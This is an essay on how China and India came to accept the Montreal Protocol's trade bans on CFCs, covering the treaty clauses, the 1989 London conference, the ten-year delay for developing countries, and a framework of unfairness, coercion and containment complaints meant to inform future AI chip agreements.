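# How China and India came to accept the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and what is different about AI

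## CFCs, the ozone treaty and three complaints a restricted country can make

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the making and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which were once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. The treaty also bans trade in the chemicals with countries that stay outside it. China and India refused to join in 1989. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the treaty's members had rewritten several clauses and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Every UN member state now belongs. If current policies hold, most of the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040, and the part over Antarctica by about 2066, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

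### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. All the ozone in the atmosphere would form a layer only about three millimetres thick if it were brought down to the ground, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a guide from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a harmful band of ultraviolet light. More UV-B at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts, weakens people's immune systems, and harms crops and aquatic life.

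Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are non-toxic and unreactive. Because they are unreactive, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they can drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them, which frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. That oxygen atom then combines with a loose one to form more ordinary oxygen, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times.

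Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists working in the United States, published the theory in 1974. They assumed that releases would continue at about 800,000 tons a year, the rate of production in 1972, and calculated that within 30 years this would put enough chlorine into the stratosphere to destroy 20 to 40% of the ozone (Rajan 1994, *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*). Nobody had measurements to back this up until May 1985, when a British team reported a steady loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, two weeks after governments had agreed the treaty, an expedition organised by NASA tied the loss to chlorine.

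A CFC molecule can last between 40 and 150 years, long enough for winds to mix it through the whole atmosphere. Gas that leaks from a refrigerator in Delhi therefore has the same effect on the ozone layer as gas that leaks from one in Detroit. Because every country's emissions spread this way, no country can protect the ozone above it by cutting only its own.

Ozone loss harms some nations more than others. It is worst near the poles, and dark skin gives some protection against the cancers that ultraviolet light causes. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, therefore goes too far in holding that it harms all nations equally. M. S. Swaminathan, a former president of the International Union for the Conservation of Nature, told Rajan that people in India tended to dismiss skin cancer as "the white man's problem". Cataracts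 and crop damage are harder to dismiss. Still, India's government could reasonably think that it had less to lose from a thinner ozone layer than Australia's did, and this affects how much it would pay to prevent the thinning.

### Why small producers mattered

In the late 1980s the developed countries made about 85% of the world's CFCs, the Soviet Union 9 to 10%, and all the developing countries together about 5%. One American company, Du Pont, made about 25%. India made less than half a percent, which is one reason its government sent nobody to the first ozone negotiations. Rajan reports that officials thought the countries that had caused the problem should deal with it.

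Consumption was a little less lopsided than production. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), from the treaty's administrative office, puts world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 at about 1.17 million tonnes. Developing countries accounted for roughly 12% of that. The 5% and 12% figures come from different estimates and do not cover quite the same chemicals, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. It does suggest that poorer countries as a group bought a good part of their supply from richer ones, and a trade ban could cut off those imports.

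The worry was that CFC use would grow in China and India. The two countries had 35% of the world's population, and demand for refrigerators was rising in both. By 1989, according to Pfluger, China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four. India's plants produced about 7,000 tons that year but could make 15,000, and its government had approved further expansion in 1988.

*Projections of Consumption of Products Using Chlorofluorocarbons in Developing Countries* (Kohler, Haaga and Camm, 1987), a study for the RAND research institute, projected CFC use in each country up to 2000. It measured how ownership of cars and refrigerators, imports of air conditioning machinery and the use of CFCs in sprays rose with income per head, then applied that relationship to forecasts of population and economic growth. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would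 double the world's 1986 output of CFCs even if all four kept to the treaty's original rules. Such forecasts assume that a family buying its first refrigerator in 1999 gets the same technology as a family in 1979. That was a fair assumption in 1987, because the substitutes were not yet on the market. *CFC abatement* (Rosencranz and Milligan, 1990) likewise described developing countries' use as small but liable to grow greatly within a decade.

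Under the treaty, a developing country qualifies for special treatment while it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. China and India had roughly 1.9 billion people, so if both had grown to that ceiling, they would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, close to half of what the whole world used in 1986. In March 1988, the scientists who had analysed the NASA expedition's data concluded that the Antarctic hole would never close unless emissions fell by more than 85%. If consumption is a fair stand-in for emissions, that left about 176,000 tonnes a year for the whole world. China and India, which had played almost no part in causing the damage, could have used about three times that amount.

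### Free-riding and the factories that move

The ozone layer is what economists call a public good, because one country's benefit from it doesn't reduce another's and no country can be excluded. This tempts countries to free-ride. A country that stays out of the treaty benefits from nearly all the ozone that the members save, without having to cut its own CFCs.

A country can free-ride even when it understands the harm and cares about it. Before China joined the treaty, a spokesman for its environmental agency, quoted by Pfluger, acknowledged that a fifth of humanity was Chinese and would suffer if the ozone layer broke down. But the spokesman said "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

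A country outside the treaty can also undermine it. When members limit their own production, CFCs become scarce and their price rises. American regulators expected this, and predicted windfall profits for the companies still allowed to produce. A factory outside the treaty could sell at the higher price with no limit on its output. Companies inside would then have a reason to move production abroad. Members would lose jobs, and the world's emissions would fall by much less than the members had cut, or not at all.

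The trade bans were meant to address both problems. Rajan records that the developed countries gave three reasons for them: to protect members' industries from competitors who faced no limits, to give more countries a reason to join, and to discourage factories from moving to non-members. A government outside the treaty, such as India's, could read the last reason as an attempt to discourage factories in its own country. The members' stated purpose was to protect the ozone layer, but the same rule would also have served a country that only wanted to keep the chemical industry for itself.

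### The dates

The treaty's history up to India's accession is short. The Ozone Secretariat gives the official dates of everything here except the 1989 conference, which comes from Rajan:

- **22 March 1985.** Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which commits them to cooperate on research but requires no cuts.
- **16 September 1987.** Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, with cuts and trade bans. It enters into force on 1 January 1989.
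- **March 1989.** Britain and UNEP hold a conference in London to win over countries still outside. China and India decline to join the treaty as it stands.
- **29 June 1990.** The members, meeting in London, adopt the London Amendment, which creates the fund and changes several clauses that developing countries had called unequal.
- **14 June 1991.** China accedes.
- **19 June 1992.** India accedes.

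China joined almost a year after the amendment and India almost two years after it, so any explanation of why they joined has to allow for the delay. Some accounts combine the last three entries. Pfluger, for instance, says both countries signed in June 1990.

### Three complaints

A country subject to a trade restriction can object to it in at least three ways, which people often confuse. It can call the restriction unfair, meaning that the rule treats countries unequally or puts the burden on the wrong ones. It can call it coercive, meaning that the threat behind the rule leaves a country no real choice about joining. It can also call it containment, meaning that the restriction exists to keep a rival weak, whatever its stated purpose.

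A hypothetical case shows how the three complaints differ. Seven towns share a lake. Six of them are rich, and for decades their tanneries have poured a cheap curing salt into the water, and the fish are dying. The six towns agree to stop using the salt and to buy no leather from any town that still uses it. The seventh town, Sedge, is poor and has one small tannery.

Sedge's council might object that the other towns killed the fish and now expect Sedge to pay full price for a substitute that their own firms sell. This complaint of unfairness is about the terms, and the six towns can address it by paying for the substitute or giving Sedge more time, without changing the boycott.

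Suppose the six have offered all that, and that they also buy nearly all of Sedge's leather. The council may find the terms generous and still complain of coercion, saying it never had a choice because the boycott would close the tannery within a year. Offering more money would not resolve this complaint, though it might make the council less likely to raise it.

Finally, suppose that Sedge's leather has improved and begun to take customers from the other towns. The council offers to give up the salt, but the six towns keep the boycott and forbid their firms to sell Sedge the substitute. The council then has a complaint of containment, because it concludes that the fish were an excuse and that its neighbours want the tannery shut.

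The boycott is nearly the same in each version, but Sedge can end it in some and not in others. A threat meant to make a country join is useless unless it is lifted once the country joins. Countries that want to keep a rival weak have no such reason to lift a restriction, and may not be asking the rival to do anything at all. So the most telling fact about a trade restriction is often whether it is lifted when the target complies.

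### What would count as evidence

Governments seldom label their complaints, so one has to infer them from conduct. Each complaint should leave somewhat different traces:

| Complaint | Official statements | Amendments proposed | Retaliation | Refusal to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Others caused the harm and should pay | Money, longer deadlines, equal votes and duties | Unlikely while talks go on | Ends when the terms improve, even if the trade ban stays |
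| Coercion | We would have to join on any terms | Removal or weakening of the trade ban | Possible, to make the threat costly | Ends when the ban starts to hurt, even if the terms stay the same |
| Containment | The stated purpose is a pretext | Few, since no wording would help | Likely, along with a drive for self-sufficiency | Continues, or ends without the restriction being lifted |

Refusal to join is the weakest of these kinds of evidence on its own, because a country could refuse over any of the three complaints or simply to free-ride. It becomes informative only if we know what ended the refusal.

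Statements are better evidence, but governments have reasons to slant them. A country that hopes for money will emphasize unfairness, because that is the complaint money can settle. A country may also prefer not to admit that it gave in to a threat, so silence about coercion is weak evidence that there was none.

Strong language can also make a complaint of unfairness sound like an accusation of containment. At the London meeting of June 1990, Malaysia's representative warned of "environmental colonialism" in response to American proposals on how the new fund should work, including more votes for the biggest donors. The representative asked for treatment as an equal partner.

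Some of the plainest charges of a hidden motive in the ozone talks came from Europe. Before the Montreal meeting, European chemical firms alleged that the United States wanted to ban CFCs only to open markets for American substitutes, in which Du Pont had a head start. This is close to a complaint of containment but not quite one, since a company can want a rival's customers without anyone wanting the rival's country to be weak. It does show that people at the time could accuse a country of a hidden motive when they believed it had one.

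Proposed amendments are probably the best evidence of the four, because a government has to choose which clauses to contest, and a draft text leaves less room for rhetoric than a speech. China and India had the opportunity to propose them. UNEP's *Final Report* on the 1989 amendment talks lists both among the non-members present.

The question is which of the three complaints China and India made about the ozone treaty, and why they came to accept its trade restrictions. Possible reasons include the extra ten years the treaty gave developing countries, the fund, and the fact that no great power saw refrigerants as a source of military or economic supremacy. Advanced AI chips are different, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. Anyone who hopes to model an AI agreement on the ozone treaty needs to know which of these reasons persuaded China and India.

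## The 1987 treaty: trade bans on outsiders and a ten-year delay for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol first set limits for its own members on five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the treaty as governments first adopted it. Developed countries had to hold their consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. For halons, they only had to freeze consumption, from 1992. Similar limits applied to production. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

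Article 4 dealt with trade between members and everyone else. Article 5 gave poorer members more time.

### What Article 4 required

The table sets the 1987 rules beside those now in force, which appear in UNEP's *Article 4*.

| Paragraph | Rule in 1987 | Date | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every party bans imports of the chemicals from non-parties | 1 January 1990 | More chemicals |
| 2 | Developing-country parties may not export the chemicals to non-parties | 1 January 1993 | Now binds every party |
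| 3 | Parties list products containing the chemicals, then ban imports of them from non-parties | List by 1 January 1992, ban within a year of its taking effect | More chemicals |
| 4 | Parties decide whether they can also ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them | By 1 January 1994 | Dropped in 1993 |
| 5 | Parties discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals | From the start | "To the fullest practicable extent" |
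| 6 | Parties give no new subsidies, aid, credit or insurance for exports that would help a non-party make the chemicals | From the start | More chemicals |
| 7 | Paragraphs 5 and 6 do not cover recycling, destruction or substitutes | From the start | More chemicals |
| 8 | Parties may allow imports from a non-party that they find in full compliance | From the start | Now covers exports to it as well |

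Under paragraph 1, a CFC factory outside the treaty would lose its customers inside it from January 1990. That ban alone would have been easy to get round, because the treaty does not count CFCs inside a finished product as a controlled substance, so a non-party could have put the gas into refrigerators and exported those. Paragraph 3 was meant to close this gap. In June 1991 the members agreed on a list of six kinds of product: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical spray cans, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastics). The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation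 of mostly rich countries.

Paragraph 4 could have extended the trade restrictions much further, to goods that were made using CFCs but contained little or none of them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs and food flash-frozen with them. In 1993 the treaty's technical panel reported that traces would be very expensive to detect in some goods and impossible in others, so the members gave up the idea. But a government deciding in 1989 whether to join could not have known that, and had to allow for the chance that it would one day lose its electronics exports if it stayed out.

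However, paragraphs 3 and 4 bound only members that did not object to the lists. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, argued that this loophole and the slow timetable would seriously undermine the incentive to join.

The technology clauses were even weaker. Members only had to "discourage" exports of CFC technology, not prohibit them, and the ban on subsidies did not stop a private company from selling a plant with its own money. The large producers in Western Europe, North America and Australia jointly promised not to sell or license their manufacturing technology to non-parties, but Gallagher notes that this promise did not cover production facilities.

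Paragraph 7 weakens the complaint that the treaty was a form of containment. It left members free to sell non-parties substitutes for CFCs, and even to subsidise the sale, whereas the towns refused to sell Sedge a substitute for its curing salt. A government trying to hold back a rival's chemical industry would probably not have allowed such sales.

### An export ban for poorer members only

Paragraph 2 was odd because it restricted exports to non-parties only for developing countries. From 1993, a company in Mexico, one of the few developing countries to join early, could not have sold CFCs to a non-party, while a French or American company could have gone on selling to the same customer.

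UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), from July, two months before the Montreal conference, requires every party to ban imports from non-parties. It also requires every party to ban exports to non-parties, but that text is in square brackets, the usual sign that negotiators had not agreed. By September, the export ban applied only to developing countries.

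Developed exporters did face a milder rule in Article 3(c). From 1993 a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. For example, a developed country with a consumption limit of 80 tonnes might make 90, use 80 at home and sell ten to a non-party. Its consumption, which the old accounting would put at a legal 80 tonnes, is 90 under the new rule, so it must either stop the sale or take ten tonnes away from its own users. The OECD explains the rule as a way to make exporters persuade their customers to join.

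This accounting rule would hardly have limited a developing member's exports, which is probably why the drafters wanted something stronger. India's limit would have been more than 30 times what it produced, so it could have exported a great deal to non-parties, counted it all as its own consumption, and stayed within the treaty. That was a reason to ban exports by developing members, but an equal ban on all members would have stopped the same trade. Instead, the clause let rich countries keep exporting to non-parties if they counted the exports as their own consumption, while barring poor countries from exporting to them at all. The members extended the ban to everyone in June 1990, after India had pressed for the change.

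The original treaty was also less threatening than some later accounts suggest. Under the 1987 text, a non-party could still have bought CFCs from developed countries, though once the accounting changed in 1993 it would have competed for them with those countries' own users. The OECD writes that a non-party faced losing access to the chemicals entirely, but that is true only of the amended treaty.

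Some developing countries had agreed to all this. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records a declaration by Egypt's delegate, on their behalf, that nothing in Article 2, which contains the cuts, would affect "the agreement reached" on Articles 3(c), 4 and 5. They seem to have regarded the export rules and the ten-year delay as parts of one bargain. China took part in the conference and India sent an observer, but neither made a declaration of its own. The only objection to the trade article in the Final Act came from the Soviet Union, whose delegate wanted members to be free to honour commitments they had already made.

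### Trade law and the outsider who complies

Bans like these would normally conflict with trade law. In 1987 the main rules were those of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). With some exceptions, a GATT member had to treat all other members' goods the same and could not ban imports or exports. A country that refused CFCs from India while accepting them from France would have broken both rules unless an exception applied.

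A sub-group of the negotiators discussed this in Vienna in February 1987 and provisionally concluded that an exception applied (UNEP, *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues*, 1987). The sub-group thought the bans would be covered by GATT's Article XX(b), which permits measures to protect human, animal or plant life or health, as long as governments could clearly show that the measures were not arbitrary or unjustifiable. It thought Article XX(g), on conserving exhaustible natural resources, might cover them too. It cited the treaty on trade in endangered species as a precedent.

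Several of the experts preferred to argue instead that there would be no discrimination to justify if the bans exempted non-parties that could prove they were keeping to the treaty's limits. Members would then be treating countries differently based on what they did to the ozone layer rather than whether they had signed the treaty.

At the next round of talks, in Geneva in April, GATT's legal expert agreed that Article XX(b) would cover the trade article. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the expert also warned that only GATT's members could settle the matter, normally after one of them had complained about another, and that a complaint would be more likely the more goods the treaty covered. The expert called this second point practical, not legal. India could have complained as a member of GATT, but China was not a member. The argument was still untested when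 the OECD reviewed the question in 1997, because no member had brought a formal case.

The exemption for countries that complied without joining changed from draft to draft. In the February draft, it appeared in brackets beside almost every paragraph of the trade article, with no time limit. The April and July drafts made it temporary. Under the July draft, it would last two or three years, after which a complying country would need the members' permission to keep trading without joining. The final text dropped the time limit but required a meeting of the members to confirm that the country complied.

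In principle, this exemption weakens any complaint of coercion, since a country could keep selling to members without joining. But it was almost worthless to a poor country, because it required full compliance with Article 2, the rich countries' timetable, and Article 5 offered the ten-year delay only to parties. India consumed 2,390 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, according to OECD figures. To qualify from outside, it would have had to freeze consumption at about that level in 1989 and cut it to roughly 1,200 tonnes by 1998. If it joined, it could let consumption grow for ten years. An outsider using the exemption also had to comply with Article 4, which meant refusing CFCs from other outsiders. The exemption might have suited a rich country that did not want to sign the treaty, but India and China would have given up more by using it than by joining.

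### Which countries the drafters had in mind

Gallagher gives much the same three reasons for the bans as Rajan does, describing the clauses as an attempt to "remove, as far as possible, any competitive advantage of noncompliance". At Geneva in April 1987, the American delegate said the United States wanted as many countries as possible to take part, and wanted the treaty to be "unprofitable" for those that did not accept their share of responsibility. Some negotiators later thought the main aim had been participation, while others thought it had been to stop factories moving, with higher membership as a side effect.

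The governments that wrote the trade article worried mainly about one another. The United States and the European Community together consumed about 707,000 tonnes in 1986, around 60% of the world total, and each suspected the other would benefit more from any deal.

American companies had already lost one market for CFCs in 1978, when the United States banned them in most spray cans. Only a handful of other Western countries did anything similar. According to Gallagher, American officials feared that if they acted alone again, their own industry would lose the most. In October 1986, Du Pont announced that it could have substitutes on the market in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. American industry now had something to gain from a treaty that bound every country, because it would create a worldwide market for the substitutes.

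The European Community instead wanted to limit production, on the grounds that chemicals that are never made cannot be emitted and that a few factories are easier to police than millions of users. The choice also had commercial consequences. If a treaty limits only production, an exporting country can meet its target by selling less abroad, without reducing its own use. If it limits only consumption, companies can keep their factories busy by selling more in their competitors' markets. The final treaty limits both, which the OECD describes as a way to avoid giving any one region a commercial advantage.

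A large producer that stayed outside the treaty could have undercut both sides. At Geneva, the Community asked for a ban on CFC imports from countries that had not signed or implemented the treaty, starting at the same time as the first freeze. It also argued against cuts so deep that significant producers would refuse to sign. The Soviet Union was an obvious candidate to refuse, and the drafters accommodated it. Article 2.6 allowed a developed country to finish CFC plants that it had begun or contracted for before September 1987, provided they were already in its national plans. Gallagher reports that the Soviet Union had obtained this concession for itself.

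The negotiators did give developing countries some attention. At Geneva, a US Environmental Protection Agency official said that the forecasts probably underestimated how fast CFC use would grow in these countries, while European industry representatives questioned the growth rates. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted the first freeze to cover any major producer or user in the developing world. But China and India were not among the 33 countries that sent experts to the Geneva meeting, and Ghana's representative complained that few developing countries had taken part in the drafting.

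This makes it unlikely that anyone designed Article 4 to contain China or India. The clauses applied to any non-party, and the governments that wrote them were chiefly guarding against competitors in other industrial countries. But the industrial countries then joined, and very few developing countries other than Mexico followed before June 1990, so the restrictions came to fall mostly on poor countries. China and India had little part in writing the clauses, which gives them good grounds to call the result unfair, even if nobody intended it.

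### The ten-year delay

Article 5 let a developing country that stayed under 0.3 kilograms per person delay each of the treaty's steps by ten years. Under the 1987 timetable, its freeze would begin in mid-1999, its 20% cut in 2003 and its 50% cut in 2008.

The treaty did not define a developing country. At their first meeting, in May 1989, the members agreed to count the 126 states of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, together with Albania, China, Mongolia and Namibia. So when China declined to join at the London conference in March 1989, it did not yet have formal confirmation that it would qualify as a developing country.

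The final terms were more generous than the drafts. In July 1987 the negotiators were still choosing between a delay of five or ten years, and between a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms. They settled on ten years and 0.3 kilograms. The threshold became stricter in one respect, because the treaty also made it a limit that a country must not exceed during the delay. In the earlier drafts, a country qualified through its consumption in 1986, and nothing limited how much its consumption could grow after that during the delay.

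The starting point for the later cuts was also generous. Rich countries had to cut from their 1986 level, but a developing country would cut from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms a head if that was lower. This perversely rewarded developing countries for using more CFCs in the mid-1990s, because they could then use more afterwards, up to that limit. A government that expected to join therefore had some reason to let its refrigerator factories install CFC equipment and replace it later.

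The ten-year delay was only for meeting a country's "basic domestic needs", a phrase the treaty left undefined. Gallagher records that people at first took it to include exports, until the members decided in May 1989 that it did not let a country expand its output of products containing CFCs to supply other countries. India could therefore use the ten years to make refrigerators for Indian families, but not to become a large exporter of them.

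Rich countries could exceed their own production limits by 10% of their 1986 output, and by 15% from 1998, partly to supply developing members. According to the OECD, the purpose was to secure those countries' supplies without encouraging them to build new plants. This would have reassured a country that imported its CFCs, but a country like India, which had its own factories and had approved more, could easily have seen it as a way to keep the market for producers in rich countries.

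In Article 5, the members also promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, but they did not specify an amount or an institution to provide it.

### What 0.3 kilograms a head allowed

India had about 850 million people, so its ceiling was about 255,000 tonnes a year. It could have multiplied its 1989 output of about 7,000 tonnes by 36 and stayed within the treaty. China had about 1.1 billion people and a ceiling of about 330,000 tonnes, seven times the 46,600 tonnes it consumed in 1986.

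The ceilings were legal maximums, not forecasts. In a study of the treaty's cost to India, cited by Gallagher, the consultants Touche Ross projected that the country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals would double between 1990 and 1996 if nothing restrained it, and reach four and a half times the 1990 level by 2010. Starting from 7,000 tonnes, that comes to about 31,500 tonnes, an eighth of the ceiling. China, growing from a much larger base, consumed 90,900 tonnes in 1994, nearly double the 1986 figure but little more than a quarter of what Article 5 allowed.

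In the short run, then, the delay did very little harm to the ozone layer. If India had kept using 7,000 tonnes a year, it would have used 70,000 tonnes over the ten years, about what the whole world used in three weeks of 1986. China, at 46,600 tonnes a year, would have used about as much as the world did in five months of 1986. Egypt's representative had argued at Geneva that an exemption for developing countries would not by itself increase emissions dramatically.

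In the longer run, the treaty's effect depended on whether developing countries' consumption kept growing unchecked. They consumed about 140,000 tonnes in 1986 and the rest of the world about 1.03 million, so halving the rich countries' consumption would save about 515,000 tonnes a year. If all the developing countries had stayed outside the treaty and followed the path that Touche Ross projected for India, they would have been using about 630,000 tonnes a year after two decades. That increase of 490,000 tonnes would have offset nearly all of the rich countries' saving. If they had joined and followed the path projected for India, their consumption would have doubled to about 280,000 tonnes by the mid-1990s, been held at that level from 1999, and fallen back to 140,000 in 2008.

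These estimates extend one consultancy's projection for one country to the whole developing world, and they don't account for the possibility that factories would have switched to substitutes anyway. But the gap between the two outcomes is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. Giving developing countries ten more years did little harm as long as they joined, while their staying out for good could have undone the treaty.

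China alone could have done much of the damage. Gallagher cites a calculation that if every person in China used one more ordinary CFC spray can a year, the emissions would equal all the United States was due to save under the treaty. That is roughly consistent with half of American consumption in 1986, which was about 182,000 tonnes, or about 165 grams for each of China's 1.1 billion people.

The ceiling alone would have offered little protection. Developing countries had about three-quarters of the world's 5.2 billion people, so they could together have used as much as the whole world did in 1986 without exceeding it. The treaty's safeguard was the cuts scheduled after the delay, which applied only to countries that joined.

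The same numbers looked less generous to India and China. Americans used about 1.5 kilograms each in 1986. After the treaty's cuts were complete, they could still use about 0.75 kilograms each, two and a half times the most it would ever allow per person in India or China.

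## 1989 to 1990: China and India refuse, and India gets the export ban rewritten

The trade bans surprised the Indian government because it had only an observer in Montreal, without the power to negotiate. In December 1987 *The Hindu*, a national newspaper, criticised the government's "inaction at Montreal". The government answered that it was studying the issue, and it took more than a year to settle on a policy.

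Cautious scientists were one cause of the delay. A. P. Mitra, the government's chief scientific adviser on ozone, told a conference in February 1989 that India produced 0.003 kilograms of CFCs per person, a hundredth of the treaty's ceiling, so controls there would have "only moral and promotional value". India's 1989 output of 7,000 tons works out to about 0.008 kilograms per person, still far below the ceiling. K. Chaterjee, a former consultant to the environment ministry, thought the lack of data was a convenient excuse. By this account, several scientists worried about India's already thin ozone, but their seniors did not want to alarm the public or be blamed for diverting scarce money.

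The government also consulted industry, which had more to lose than Mitra's figure suggests. About 80% of India's CFCs went into refrigeration and air conditioning, and the defence, atomic energy and space programmes used CFCs too. Indian firms had begun selling refrigerators to the Soviet Union and the Middle East. India was apparently the only one of the developing world's four big CFC users with a surplus to export. The others were China, Brazil and South Korea, and South Korea had shown interest in buying India's surplus.

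The treaty threatened these exports whether India joined or not. If India stayed out and members banned products containing CFCs, it could lose its refrigerator sales to the Soviet Union, which was a member. If it joined, Article 4.2 would require it from 1993 to stop selling CFCs to South Korea, which was not a member.

### What the two governments said in London

Britain had some reason to expect a better response from China. Its environment secretary held talks in Beijing in December 1988, and a junior minister then told Parliament that China had given "an enthusiastic and positive response" to the planned conference, according to *Beijing ministerial visit* in Hansard, the official record of debates.

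The conference ran from 5 to 7 March 1989 (Hansard, 1989). According to UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989), 123 countries attended, 80 of them represented by ministers or their equivalents. The European Community had just agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and the United States followed. Governments were therefore asking China and India to sign a treaty that halved CFC use while announcing that they meant to phase out CFCs entirely, so nobody could tell a new member what it would eventually have to do.

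Z. A. Ansari, India's environment minister, rejected the treaty as it stood. The Indian delegation argued that rich countries had damaged the ozone layer through decades of wasteful use of ozone-depleting chemicals, so they should repair it and had a moral duty to pass on the technology for substitutes. It also called similar limits for all countries deeply unjust when production and consumption were so unequal. This last argument left out the ten-year delay for developing countries, but it had some force because the gap between American and Indian allowances was permanent.

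Ansari called the treaty's promises of technical help "delightfully vague" and rejected the idea that poor countries should have to buy substitutes from multinationals on purely commercial terms. Ansari proposed a global fund to pay for the technology, and argued that this would not be charity because developed countries themselves applied the "polluter pays" principle.

China made much the same case. Liu Ming-pu, vice chairman of its State Commission for Environmental Protection, asked for a "more equitable formula" for poor countries' consumption limits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989). China proposed an International Ozone Protection Fund, paid for by the main producers in developed countries, to support research into substitutes and transfer them "free of charge". Free transfer went further than India's request for technology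 on non-commercial terms.

All of these are complaints of unfairness, about who caused the damage, who should pay and how much each country may use. Rich countries could have met all of them without changing the trade bans, and in the press reports neither Ansari nor Liu asked for the bans to be lifted. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990) that both governments had warned they would not sign unless developed countries paid much of their costs. A government that thought concern about the ozone layer was a pretext would have had little reason to name a price for joining.

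Cost was another serious obstacle. Talbot (1992), in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, reports that a common CFC cost 50 cents a pound in 1987 and that a substitute refrigerant was projected to cost $3 in 1994. China and India had also invested heavily in equipment that used CFCs.

### The suspicion of Northern domination

Indian officials came closest to complaining of containment when they spoke privately. Some in the environment ministry saw the treaty as one more Northern effort to dominate the South. They thought its rules made poor countries more dependent, enriched Northern companies and protected polluters instead of penalising them. The evidence for this includes a September 1990 interview with V. P. Jauhari, a deputy secretary in the ministry, so hindsight may have affected it.

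The officials had some grounds for suspicion. In April 1989 the European producers' trade body recommended that developing countries concentrate on learning to use the new chemicals, because making them required a lot of capital and complex processes. It wanted to leave the transfer of manufacturing technology to individual companies and "normal business practices". India's ambassador to Finland, K. P. Fabian, heard the same from governments and companies at the first meeting of the treaty's members, in Helsinki that May.

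Even so, the suspicion was mostly about profit. Sedge's neighbours forbade their firms to sell it the substitute, whereas Indian officials feared that Northern firms would gladly sell to India at whatever price they chose once it had shut its own factories. The firms' reluctance to share manufacturing technology is closer to containment, since it could have kept India out of the new industry. But a company that guards its patents against every competitor is not singling out India, and the Indian government asked for better terms within the treaty and never rejected it outright.

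### How much we know about China

The Chinese record is thin compared with the Indian one. The best account of the internal debate, Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003), relies heavily on interviews Zhao conducted in 1997, eight years after the refusal.

In 1987 China's cabinet, the State Council, told the environment agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of signing. The chemical ministry feared that imported substitutes would damage its industry and close CFC factories, most of which were new. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs and that joining would hold back growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, favoured joining. According to Zhao and Ortolano, the ministries involved were "preoccupied with trade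 issues" because of Article 4. They eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty provided for financial and technical aid.

So the trade bans mattered a lot in Beijing, even though Liu's reported remarks in London do not mention them. Chinese officials may have seen the bans as an ordinary disadvantage of staying out, to be weighed against the disadvantages of joining. Or they may have resented the bans but thought it unwise to say so while asking for money. The interviews fit the first explanation a little better, because they describe ministries weighing the options rather than protesting, but a few recollections from 1997 cannot settle the question.

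### Why India hesitated to fight

After speaking strongly in London, India sent no delegation to Helsinki two months later and left Fabian to attend as an observer. China's delegates brought a paper proposing an international fund. Britain and the United States rejected a fund, preferring existing aid arrangements, and the meeting set up a working group instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *International Climate Fund to Save Ozone Gets Lukewarm Reception*.

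The Indian government was cautious partly because it was starting to accept that ozone loss would affect India too. Ansari said soon after London that "when Doomsday comes, we are not going to be spared". The government also cared about its reputation. India had long supported solving global problems through the United Nations, and it would look inconsistent if it opposed a treaty meant to do that.

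The third consideration was pressure. Officials seem to have expected developed countries to use the trade bans in Article 4 to press India until it joined. Maneka Gandhi, a later environment minister, said as much in July 1990, after the treaty had been rewritten. This is the best evidence that India felt coerced. The expected pressure also made officials wary of challenging the treaty at all, so India's restraint in early 1989 does not show that it was content with the trade bans.

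Fabian pushed the government the other way. In a strongly worded message from Helsinki, the ambassador urged it to decide what it wanted, win over China and the Group of 77, and work out what giving up CFCs would cost. Fabian reported that other developing countries were unsure of their positions and that environmental groups such as Greenpeace seemed sympathetic. The ambassador warned that unless India became more active, the push for a complete phase-out would override the South's concerns.

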